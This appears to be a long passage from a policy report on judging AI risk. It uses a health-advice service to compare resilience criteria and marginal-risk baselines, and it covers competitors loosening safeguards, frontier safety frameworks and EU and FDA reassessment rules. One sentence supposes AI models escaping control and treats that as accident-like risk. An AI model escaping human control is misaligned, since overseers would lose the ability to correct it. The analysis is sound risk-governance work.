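- Outdated advice: nobody changes the service, but new medical guidance means that one more answer in every 1,000 is harmful.
- Permanent harm: an update raises the rate to 1.1 for two weeks, and every extra harmful answer causes a permanent injury.
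- Copies nobody can recall: the developer publishes the model so that clinics can run it themselves, then discovers a fault. The clinics' copies answer 200,000 questions a year at a rate of 5.0.

| History | Extra harmful answers | Equilibrium criterion | Resilience criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 218 in the first year | Fails: the rate leaves the band at the seventh update and doesn't return | Passes |
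| Quick withdrawal | 33 | Passes if a return is enough; fails if every version must stay in the band | Passes |
| Outdated advice | 500 after six months | Passes if testers still use the old guidance | Fails unless staff correct the advice within six months |
| Permanent harm | About 4 | Passes | Passes |
| Copies nobody can recall | 800 a year | Passes for the developer's own service | Fails if the count includes the copies |

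Slow drift passes the resilience criterion because its 218 extra harmful answers are within the yearly allowance of 500. If the drift continued, the second year would have about 737 extra harmful answers and exceed the allowance, but by then the rate would have been rising for well over a year. The equilibrium criterion works better here only because its reference level is fixed. If the developer compared each version with the previous one, every rise would be less than 0.05 and would pass.

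The quick withdrawal causes less than a sixth of the harm of the slow drift, though it looks much worse on the day. A criterion that requires only a return to 1.0 doesn't limit how high the rate goes before then, so a version at 100 per 1,000 would also pass if staff withdrew it in three days, after about 810 extra harmful answers. That version would fail the resilience criterion. It would also fail a rule that every version must stay in the band, but that rule would rank the quick withdrawal's 33 extra answers as worse than the 200 from a whole year at 1.2.

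When the advice becomes outdated, restoring an earlier version doesn't help, because it gives the same advice. Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent (2018), in *Resilience*, point out that speed of return to equilibrium is an inadequate measure when conditions are changing. Fiksel (2018), in *The New Resilience Paradigm*, warns that recovery plans usually aim to restore "normal" conditions, which may no longer be viable. The service needs what Woods calls sustained adaptability rather than rebound. A corrected version might fail the developer's tests. If the answer key still lists the old dose, testers could mark the new one as harmful, which would double the measured rate to 2.0.

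Neither criterion distinguishes permanent harm from temporary harm. If 1 in 100 harmful answers normally causes a permanent injury, the usual rate of such injuries is 0.01 per 1,000 answers. During the two weeks it is 0.11, eleven times as high, while the overall rate of harmful answers rises by only 10%. Under the resilience criterion, four permanent injuries count against the allowance of 500 the same as four rashes would.

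With the published model, the developer can fix its own service, but the copies go on giving bad advice, so the calculation of harm until withdrawal has no end date. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, argues that making some threats less likely may be more effective than building resilience to them. One of his examples is a superintelligent AI, against which he thinks people could do little to become more resilient. A faulty health-advice model is far less dangerous, but once clinics have copies, the developer has also lost its best chance to prevent the harm.

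### Conditions for choosing

An equilibrium criterion needs a reference level worth keeping, since a steady rate can be a bad one. Even a good record can have side effects, because people adapt to it. *Toward General Principles for Resilience Engineering* (Yu, Schoon and colleagues, 2020) describes how levees that stop ordinary floods encourage people to build on floodplains and forget about flooding, which leaves them less able to cope with a rare, larger flood. After several years at 1.0, clinics might likewise stop having pharmacists check the service's advice. A bad update would then injure more people than the same update would have earlier, even though the rate of harmful answers had stayed the same until then.

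The environment also has to be fairly steady. *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks*, by Yu, Rao and colleagues, bases the choice partly on how predictable the system is and on the period of analysis. Robustness, in much the same sense as Woods's, suits narrow systems over hours or days, while resilience suits decades, over which a system may have to adapt or become something else. Those periods come from work on cities and ecosystems and probably don't transfer to AI. For an AI service, it seems more useful to ask how often its questions, users or correct answers change between reviews.

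A resilience criterion depends on harm being reversible and noticed soon. Suppose an update gives bad advice about a supplement that takes six months to cause symptoms. At a rate of 5.0, the service would give about 2,000 extra harmful answers before the first complaint, even if staff then withdrew the update within an hour. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a similar problem for regulators, who may understand an AI system's effects only when it is too late to intervene. The paper compares this to pandemic lockdowns, which work best early, when people know least. But acting on so little information will also block some harmless updates, so early intervention is easier to justify for delayed or permanent harm than for faults that show up within a day.

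Slowing recovery can be a warning. Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent note that a system may take longer to return as it approaches the limit of what it can absorb. If staff needed three days to fix a fault in January, five in June and nine in November, and each fault raised the rate to 5.0, the faults would cause about 190 extra harmful answers that year, well within the allowance. But the next fault might take much longer to fix. The November fault may also have simply been harder, so the developer would need to compare similar faults, preferably ones it had planted in rehearsals.

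Neither criterion measures who bears the harm while staff are fixing the problem. If every extra harmful answer in the quick withdrawal went to people asking about insulin, and they asked 2% of all questions, then about one in five of the answers they received over those three days was seriously harmful. That seems hard to reconcile with Hansson's condition that risk-taking be fair to the people exposed, even though the total was only 33 harmful answers.

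### Whether resilience replaces risk assessment

Risk scholars have argued for years about a similar choice. In *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, Aven and Thekdi (2018) trace the argument to calls by leaders, including former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, for a "shift from risk to resilience", largely in response to climate change.

The case for treating resilience separately is that risk assessment requires people to know what might go wrong. Linkov and Trump (2019), in *The Science and Practice of Resilience*, call risk and resilience "fundamentally different concepts". In their account, people use risk assessment to estimate the likelihood and consequences of particular events and to strengthen the parts of a system those events threaten. Resilience methods are "threat agnostic", meaning they examine how the system performs under disruption,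 whatever the cause. A health-advice developer that practises running without its main model is better prepared for a supplier's mistake, a cyberattack or a power cut, and doesn't need to know the probability of any of them. Linkov and Trump consider such methods essential when nobody can calculate the risk, as with a complete surprise.

In *Integrating risk and resilience approaches to catastrophe management in engineering systems*, Park, Seager and colleagues (2013) object to defining resilience as the probability that a system passes a point of no return. They argue that resilience is something a system does, by sensing, anticipating, learning and adapting, so nobody can measure it by examining the parts alone. If they are right, a developer can't show that it is resilient by listing its backups.

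Aven and Thekdi accept that an operator can add a backup without knowing which event will make it necessary. But they argue that relying on resilience alone would be "an extremely poor policy". In medicine, for example, studying why particular infections occur protects people better than only strengthening the body in general. They also point out that resources are limited. A measure can greatly improve a system's ability to cope with an event that almost never happens, while barely reducing overall risk.

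Suppose the health-advice developer can afford only one of two measures. The first would halve the harm from a fault that occurs twice a year and causes 100 extra harmful answers each time, so it would prevent 100 a year. The second would prevent 9,000 harmful answers if the supplier's whole system failed. If the chance of that failure is 1 in 1,000 a year, the second measure prevents only 9 a year on average. If it is 1 in 50, it prevents 180. The second measure prevents more harm on average only if the chance is above about 1 in 90, and nobody is likely to know the probability that precisely. This supports Aven and Thekdi's claim that the developer needs some view of likelihood, but also Linkov and Trump's doubts about calculating it. Aven and Thekdi answer that the assessment can be broad and qualitative, as long as the developer states how strong the knowledge behind each judgement is.

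They treat resilience as part of risk, which for them combines possible events, their consequences, and the uncertainty about both. Aven (2021), in *On Some Foundational Issues Concerning the Relationship Between Risk and Resilience*, criticises a "resilience school" that counts the loss of function as risk but leaves out the recovery. His objection fits the health-advice service well, because a bad update poses less risk if staff will withdraw it in three days rather than thirty.

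The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent say that resilience analysis cannot replace risk assessment, and Yu, Schoon and colleagues call the two complementary. Aven (2019), in *The Call for a Shift from Risk to Resilience*, concludes that the call makes sense only as a request to give resilience more weight. Baum finds both approaches about equally suitable even for poorly understood threats, because people usually know something about such threats. Medieval Venice quarantined ships without knowing that bacteria caused the plague, and he thinks this counts as both risk and resilience management.

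Researchers still disagree about whether to manage risk and resilience separately. Logan, Aven and colleagues (2022), in *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience*, say that the case for separation relies on outdated ideas about risk science. For AI updates, a single measure of total harm makes sense, since harm depends on both how many bad updates get through and how long they last. But Yu, Schoon and colleagues warn that when people take safety for granted, the capacities needed in an emergency gradually weaken. A developer with good tests could lose some of its ability to recover from bad updates without any change in its total harm, so it should also measure that ability separately.

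### A combined rule

The following three-part rule was written for the health-advice service and does not come from a standard or published framework. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. Hard limit: no version goes live if tests put its rate above 1.5, and staff stop using any live version that they find above it.
2. Band: the three-month average rate, judged by current medical guidance, stays within 0.2 of a fixed reference level of 1.0. If it leaves the band, the next two updates must bring it back, and the developer releases nothing else until they do.
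3. Recovery: before each release, the developer shows that it can withdraw or correct the update everywhere within three days of noticing a fault. Extra harmful answers stay below 500 a year, counted from when the harm began.

| History | Hard limit | Band | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Passes in the first year | Fails in the eighth month | Passes in the first year |
| Quick withdrawal | Fails, so staff withdraw the version | Passes, with an average of 1.13 | Passes |
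| Outdated advice | Fails under the new guidance | Fails under the new guidance | Passes if staff correct it in time |
| Permanent harm | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Copies nobody can recall | Fails, but too late to withdraw them | Passes for the developer's own service | Fails before release |

In the case of the quick withdrawal, the version was unacceptable, but the developer may continue updating. With the published model, the developer knows before release that it won't be able to withdraw the copies. The rule therefore forbids publication even if nobody has found a fault, which means losing the benefits of a model that might have been fine.

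The band stops the slow drift after about 97 extra harmful answers instead of 218, but only if the developer can measure the rate well. If a nurse reads one answer in ten, the three-month average has a random error of about 0.2, as large as the permitted deviation. A perfectly steady service would then appear to leave the band about a third of the time. Reading every answer would reduce the error to about 0.06, but would probably require reliable automated marking.

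Staff need to check advice against new guidance regularly, because it may become outdated when there is no update to prompt a check. If they correct it after two weeks, the delay results in about 38 extra harmful answers. They may have to switch off the affected topic in the meantime, since no earlier version is safe. A rushed correction might also cause new errors and leave the rate at 1.3. That rate is outside the band but much better than 2.0, so the developer should get below the hard limit first and use the next two updates to return to the band.

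The rule fails worst on the permanent harm, which passes all three parts. A separate, lower limit on permanent injuries would help, but the developer would have to detect the problem before release. Testers would have to read about 27,000 ordinary answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of this update's harmful answers. Testing mainly with questions about dangerous doses would be quicker, but it would find only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought of. The rule is also weak against injuries that take months to appear, because the developer may not learn until long afterwards that it has exceeded the yearly allowance.

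Applying the rule separately to each group of users would reveal some of the harm that averages hide. People asking about insulin send about 55 questions a day, so a fault that made one in five of their answers harmful would produce about 11 harmful answers on the first day. A small rise would be much harder to detect, because this group normally gets only about 20 harmful answers a year. Even if staff read every answer, chance alone would often move the group's yearly rate outside a band of 0.2.

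## Judging risk against other systems

The combined rule compares the health-advice service's current rate with its rate at release. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, often estimate a new model's marginal risk instead, which is the risk it adds to a world that already has search engines, human experts and competitors' models. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline they choose.

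### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose the health-advice developer wants to release a version that gives 1.4 seriously harmful answers per 1,000, just under its hard limit of 1.5. A competitor's similar service gives 1.6 per 1,000. People who search the web get seriously harmful advice 3.0 times in 1,000, and people who ask a pharmacist get it 0.4 times. These figures are illustrative, and the table assumes a million questions a year.

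| Baseline | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Effect of the new version, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools: web search | 3.0 | 1,600 fewer |
| Human performance: the former telephone service | 2.0 | 600 fewer |
| The competitor's service | 1.6 | 200 fewer |
| The developer's own service at release | 1.0 | 400 more |
| No AI, if a quarter of users would ask a pharmacist and the rest would search | 2.35 | 950 fewer |
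| No AI, if three quarters would ask a pharmacist and the rest would search | 1.05 | 350 more |

The last two rows both describe a world without AI. They give opposite results because they are based on different guesses about what users would do instead.

The comparison with telephone staff can also mislead, although it looks more solid. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that researchers need to measure human performance more carefully before comparing AI with it. If the telephone staff mostly took difficult calls, for example, their rate of 2.0 would make the AI look better than it is. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk for military AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A nurse who misremembers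 a dose misleads one caller, whereas a model may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. This is a good reason not to rely on average error rates alone, but someone deciding whether to replace the telephone line still needs to know which service would harm fewer people.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase can represent very different amounts of harm. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. According to the paper, marginal risk is most useful for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for new dangers that AI creates.

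### Measuring what a decision changes

The main argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. Withholding a model doesn't prevent harm that people would cause with a competitor's model anyway. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. As Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate, but researchers can still compare models meaningfully.

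But a developer has to consider all its options to find out what its decision changes. The health-advice developer could release the version at 1.4, which is safer than the competitor's service, or keep its old version at 1.0. Suppose a share $s$ of its users would leave for the competitor if they didn't get the new version's features. Keeping the old version would lead to $1{,}000(1-s) + 1{,}600s$ harmful answers a year among these users, compared with 1,400 if the developer released the new one. Releasing it is better only if more than two thirds of users would otherwise leave. If 40% would leave, keeping the old version leads to 1,240 harmful answers, 160 fewer than releasing the new one.

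Some developers go further and say they might lower their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues object that the harm from accidents, including bad health advice, probably grows with the number of people who use a risky model. If the health-advice developer let its rate of harmful answers rise from 1.0 to 1.6 to match the competitor's, its users would get 600 more harmful answers a year, and the competitor's users would get no fewer.

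Deliberate misuse is different, because a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one model that will provide it. Williams and colleagues point out that a second such model adds little risk only if the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Loss of control over AI is more like an accident, since two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control carry about twice the risk of one.

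One developer's contribution can also look small because the other developers are so dangerous. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagrees, giving the example of three developers that each pose an independent 80% risk of disaster. The chance of disaster is then 99.2% with all three and 96% with two, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

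The commenter is right about the arithmetic, but the example supports the post's complaint that judging by marginal risk can justify unacceptable behaviour. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that it had added only 3.2 points. Williams and colleagues give a similar example from law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a deadly cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

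### How two developers can double the risk

Suppose two companies each run a health-advice service that gives 1.0 harmful answers per thousand questions, and they take turns releasing new versions. Each new version may have up to 10% more risk than the other company's latest, and both companies use the full 10%. Every release meets this limit, but the seventh has a rate of $1.1^7 \approx 1.95$ and the eighth has a rate of $1.1^8 \approx 2.14$. If each service answers a million questions a year, the two together now give about 4,090 harmful answers a year, up from 2,000.

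Every release after the first is 21% worse than the same company's previous version, because the competitor's system has also got worse in between. Yet each company can say that its system has never been more than 10% worse than its competitor's.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that judging each new model against a post-AI baseline may let the total risk become unacceptable even if each model looks safe enough by itself. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a riskier one. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

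Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" effect. They distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one careless company causes many others to lower their safeguards quickly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts shifting baselines with most mature safety-critical industries, which judge risk by fixed criteria against a stable baseline. It adds that comparing models with competitors' may create a false sense of safety. These papers explain how total risk could rise unnoticed, but they don't show how much it has risen this way.

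Companies may not even wait for each other's releases before accepting more risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In the example, a company that expects its competitor's next version to have a risk level of 1.21 could go straight to 1.33.

### When mutual adjustment settles

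Companies don't have to follow each other completely. Let $p$ be the rate that each company would choose alone, $w$ the weight it gives to its competitor's latest rate, $r_n$, and $m$ the extra risk that it allows itself. The next release then has a rate of

$$r_{n+1} = (1-w)p + w(1+m)r_n$$

If $w(1+m)$ is below 1, the rates settle at $(1-w)p/(1-w(1+m))$. Otherwise, if both companies start at $p$ and $m$ is positive, the rates keep rising. The table shows what happens if each company would choose a rate of 1.0 on its own and allows itself 10% extra.

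| Weight on the competitor, $w$ | Where the rates settle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

With a weight of 0.9, the rates settle at ten times what either company would have chosen alone. They would take hundreds of releases to get close to that level of 10, but would pass the hard limit of 1.5 at the sixth release.

Two companies can also get stuck at a risk level that both dislike. Suppose each can keep strict safeguards or loosen them. A company that loosens them while the other stays strict takes £2 million of business from it. Loosening also costs the company that does it £1 million in complaints and lost trust.

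If one company stays strict, the other gains £1 million by loosening its safeguards. If one loosens, the other loses £1 million by loosening too, or £2 million by staying strict. Each company therefore does better by loosening, whatever the other does. But when both loosen, each ends up £1 million worse off than if neither had, and their users get more harmful advice. This outcome is an equilibrium in the game-theory sense, because neither company gains by returning to strict safeguards alone. If legal liability raised the cost of loosening to £3 million, both would do better to stay strict.

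### What developers' policies say

Thirteen organisations had published frontier safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The table lists the five besides Anthropic's.

| Developer and version | How other systems matter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer has a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
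| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if its model's capabilities are similar to those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
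| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Read literally, Meta's test would count neither of two equally dangerous models as critical if two companies released them, because an attacker denied one could use the other instead. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

To use its provision, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

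If each health-advice company had to be safer than the other's latest version, their rates could not climb as they did in the example. But if a third company released a service with a rate of 3.0, both could rise to just under 3.0 unless the condition about overall risk prevented it. More protective safeguards also don't guarantee less risk if the model behind them is more capable.

Confirming a competitor's position would be hard. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its own models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. A developer usually knows much less about a competitor's model. If it overestimates that model's capabilities or misses some of the competitor's safeguards, it could loosen its own safeguards without good reason.

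According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open models when judging security risks, but it is less clear whether they may use competitors as a baseline for safety risks.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has changed its position on competitors several times. Williams and colleagues report that its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

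In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In version 3.4, from July 2026, it explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

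The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it promises not to weaken its current protections against helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

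Anthropic somewhat overstates how strict its old policy was. It says it had committed to acceptable absolute risk regardless of whether other developers did the same, but version 2.2 of that policy already let it lower its safeguards because of a competitor.

The change is reasonable to defend because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives false reassurance, so a weaker promise may be more useful if the company keeps it. But competitors can't rely on Anthropic's freedom to pause as they could on a promise to pause. If every developer promised to meet a standard only when confident that the others did, the industry could settle with everyone meeting it or with nobody meeting it. To reach the safer outcome, developers would need a way to check on each other. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers.

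### Comparing the remedies

Researchers and companies have suggested several ways to prevent a moving baseline from hiding an increase in risk. The table shows the first of the eight releases that each method would block.

| Rule | First release that fails |
|---|---|
| Frozen baseline: no more than 10% above the original 1.0 | Second, at 1.21 |
| Frozen baseline: no worse than the former telephone service, at 2.0 | Eighth, at 2.14 |
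| Absolute cap of 1.5 | Fifth, at 1.61 |
| At least as safe as the competitor's latest version | First, at 1.10 |
| Report the total risk without limiting it | None |

A frozen baseline gives everyone a clear and consistent standard. But in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, objects that such a baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignore it. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, nobody can now test the former telephone service on questions about a disease that appeared after it closed.

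Anthropic's current policy uses a fixed baseline for some purposes. To decide whether a model could help people develop new chemical or biological weapons, the company compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. This lets the company recognise a danger even if competitors' models are equally dangerous. The comparison doesn't determine what safeguards the company must then have.

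An absolute cap on risk avoids having to choose a baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state the most risk they will accept as a probability and severity of harm, and leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation the regulator sets the limit, at one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Khlaaf and Myers West want society to set the limits for AI through democratic deliberation. They cite Chauncey Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

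Nobody can yet measure the probability of an AI catastrophe nearly that precisely. Capping each developer's risk also doesn't cap the total. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance would be about 9.6%. To keep it near 1%, a regulator would have to limit each developer to about 0.1%, or divide the 1% unevenly among them.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop the two health-advice companies at the first step. But if a less careful company had already lowered the baseline, the others could still lower their standards to match.

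Reporting both total and marginal risk would at least make the increase visible. Alaga and Chen want developers to say which baseline they use, to be more open about what affects the risk, and to prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models, but these can't give the total for the industry. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk so that results can be compared between developers and show how risk accumulates across the industry. A regulator could add up the harmful answers from the two health-advice services, but for catastrophes that haven't happened, it would have to combine uncertain estimates from companies that use different methods and have an interest in the result.

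## Which updates need a fresh safety judgement

A developer that updates its system every month can't repeat a full safety assessment each time, and most updates wouldn't justify one. It needs a rule for deciding which updates are serious enough that the old judgement no longer covers the system. If the rule flags too few updates, unsafe versions reach users, but if it flags too many, developers may put off useful repairs to avoid the paperwork.

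### The EU AI Act: changes that nobody planned

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*, this duty applies even if the system stays with its current user.

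The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that call for a new assessment. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, so a developer would need a new assessment whenever it couldn't rule out an effect. The definition is narrower because it covers only changes that do affect compliance, so someone would have to find an effect before a new assessment was required.

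Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider settled them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption mentions only learning systems, but the definition of a substantial change also leaves out any change that the first assessment foresaw. A planned switch to a newer model might therefore not need reassessment either.

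CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, shows how hard it is to decide which changes are substantial. In its example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to pick existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, which may shift its accuracy between demographic groups. Lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings is also unclear, since it affects who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data.

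CERRE notes that, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, manufacturers doing a new assessment needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification doesn't affect. But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and education, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. So the company that would pay for a new assessment is also the first to decide whether it needs one.

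None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in service by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives developers a reason to release early and describe later changes as minor. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online copy doesn't yet show the changes. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* does say that the Act's core requirements are unchanged.

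### The FDA: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" medical algorithms and review each later update separately. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes an alternative that the FDA proposed in 2019. Once the FDA had approved a manufacturer's list of expected changes and its protocol for making them safely, the manufacturer could release those changes without seeking approval again.

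Congress gave such plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A predetermined change control plan, as the FDA calls it, has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both singly and together.

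A plan can't cover a change that takes the device outside its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Under the ordinary rules, any other change requires a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Feng and colleagues discuss ContaCT, a device that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Training it on more scans of the same kind would suit a plan well. Adding information from patients' health records would be harder to plan for, because the records and the gaps in them may change over time.

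Both the EU exemption and the FDA's plans reward developers for defining their future changes broadly. Feng and colleagues observed that the 2019 proposal gave companies a reason to define them as broadly as the FDA would allow, and CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice. A broad plan takes more work to justify at the start but avoids later reviews. If the regulator accepted a phrase such as "improvements to the model", the plan would exempt almost any update. A useful test is whether an outsider could tell, before seeing any results, if a particular update falls within the plan.

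Developers don't always update products to help users. Feng and colleagues note that medical manufacturers have sometimes changed products to extend patents, sell a supposedly improved version or make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with them. US law blocks one version of this problem. When a manufacturer seeks approval for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, it must use the version the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under a plan.

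### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and CERRE points out that general assistants lack the assessed baseline that "substantial modification" relies on. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, instead requires companies that sign it to update their safety report on a model, called a Model Report, if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the model's risk. Further training, new tools, a new pattern of use or a serious incident could all do this. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

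A provider can skip parts of this process for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must know the reference model well and normally have put it through a full assessment. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, and must have no other known difference likely to raise the risk. Because the reference model normally needs its own full assessment, a provider can't easily chain many such comparisons together.

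The provider applies these tests itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that the provider must allocate internally: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whether an update is properly checked may depend on how independent the people responsible for assurance are from the team that wants to release it.

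AI developers' frameworks have used several triggers for a fresh safety judgement. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This meant either four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3.0 introduced risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models, smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable, and deployment changes that make an earlier report inapplicable.

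| Rule | What triggers a fresh judgement | Who applies it | Do small changes count together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | The provider, subject to later checks by authorities | No express rule |
| FDA plans | A significant change outside the plan | The manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised | Yes, for changes in the plan |
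| EU code of practice | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | The provider, which reports to the EU's AI Office | In effect, since the reasons must hold for the current model |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Three to six months since the last report | Anthropic | Yes, if each report covers the current models |
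| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, an unexpected gain or changed deployment | OpenAI | No express rule |

CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it says the extra burden would need weighing. Otherwise, it wants routine changes to stay outside the regime. Leaving them out would benefit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the companies that supported the paper's series. But the periodic check would constrain these companies, and it would fill a gap in the Act.

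### What each kind of trigger misses

The size of a change is the easiest thing to measure. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model should count as a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A developer can calculate this before training starts. But three rounds at 20% each would total 60% without any one of them passing the limit, so somebody has to keep a running total.

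The size of an update is also a poor guide to its risk. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites research showing that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Deleting the health-advice service's line about checking doses with a pharmacist uses no compute and changes no weights, but it could make the service less safe. Moving the same model to faster computers may be a large engineering project that barely affects the answers.

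Measured behaviour is a more relevant trigger, but the result depends on which version is used for comparison. Suppose the health-advice developer requires a full assessment whenever the rate of harmful answers rises by more than 0.1 per 1,000. Its old model has a rate of 1.0 per 1,000 and its new model has a rate of 1.4. Each month, it sends another 10% of questions to the new model. The overall rate rises by 0.04 a month, so a comparison with the previous month never triggers an assessment, even though the rate eventually reaches 1.4. A comparison with the release version triggers one in the third month, when the rate reaches 1.12. The developer may have chosen a gradual rollout for an innocent reason, to limit the damage from a fault.

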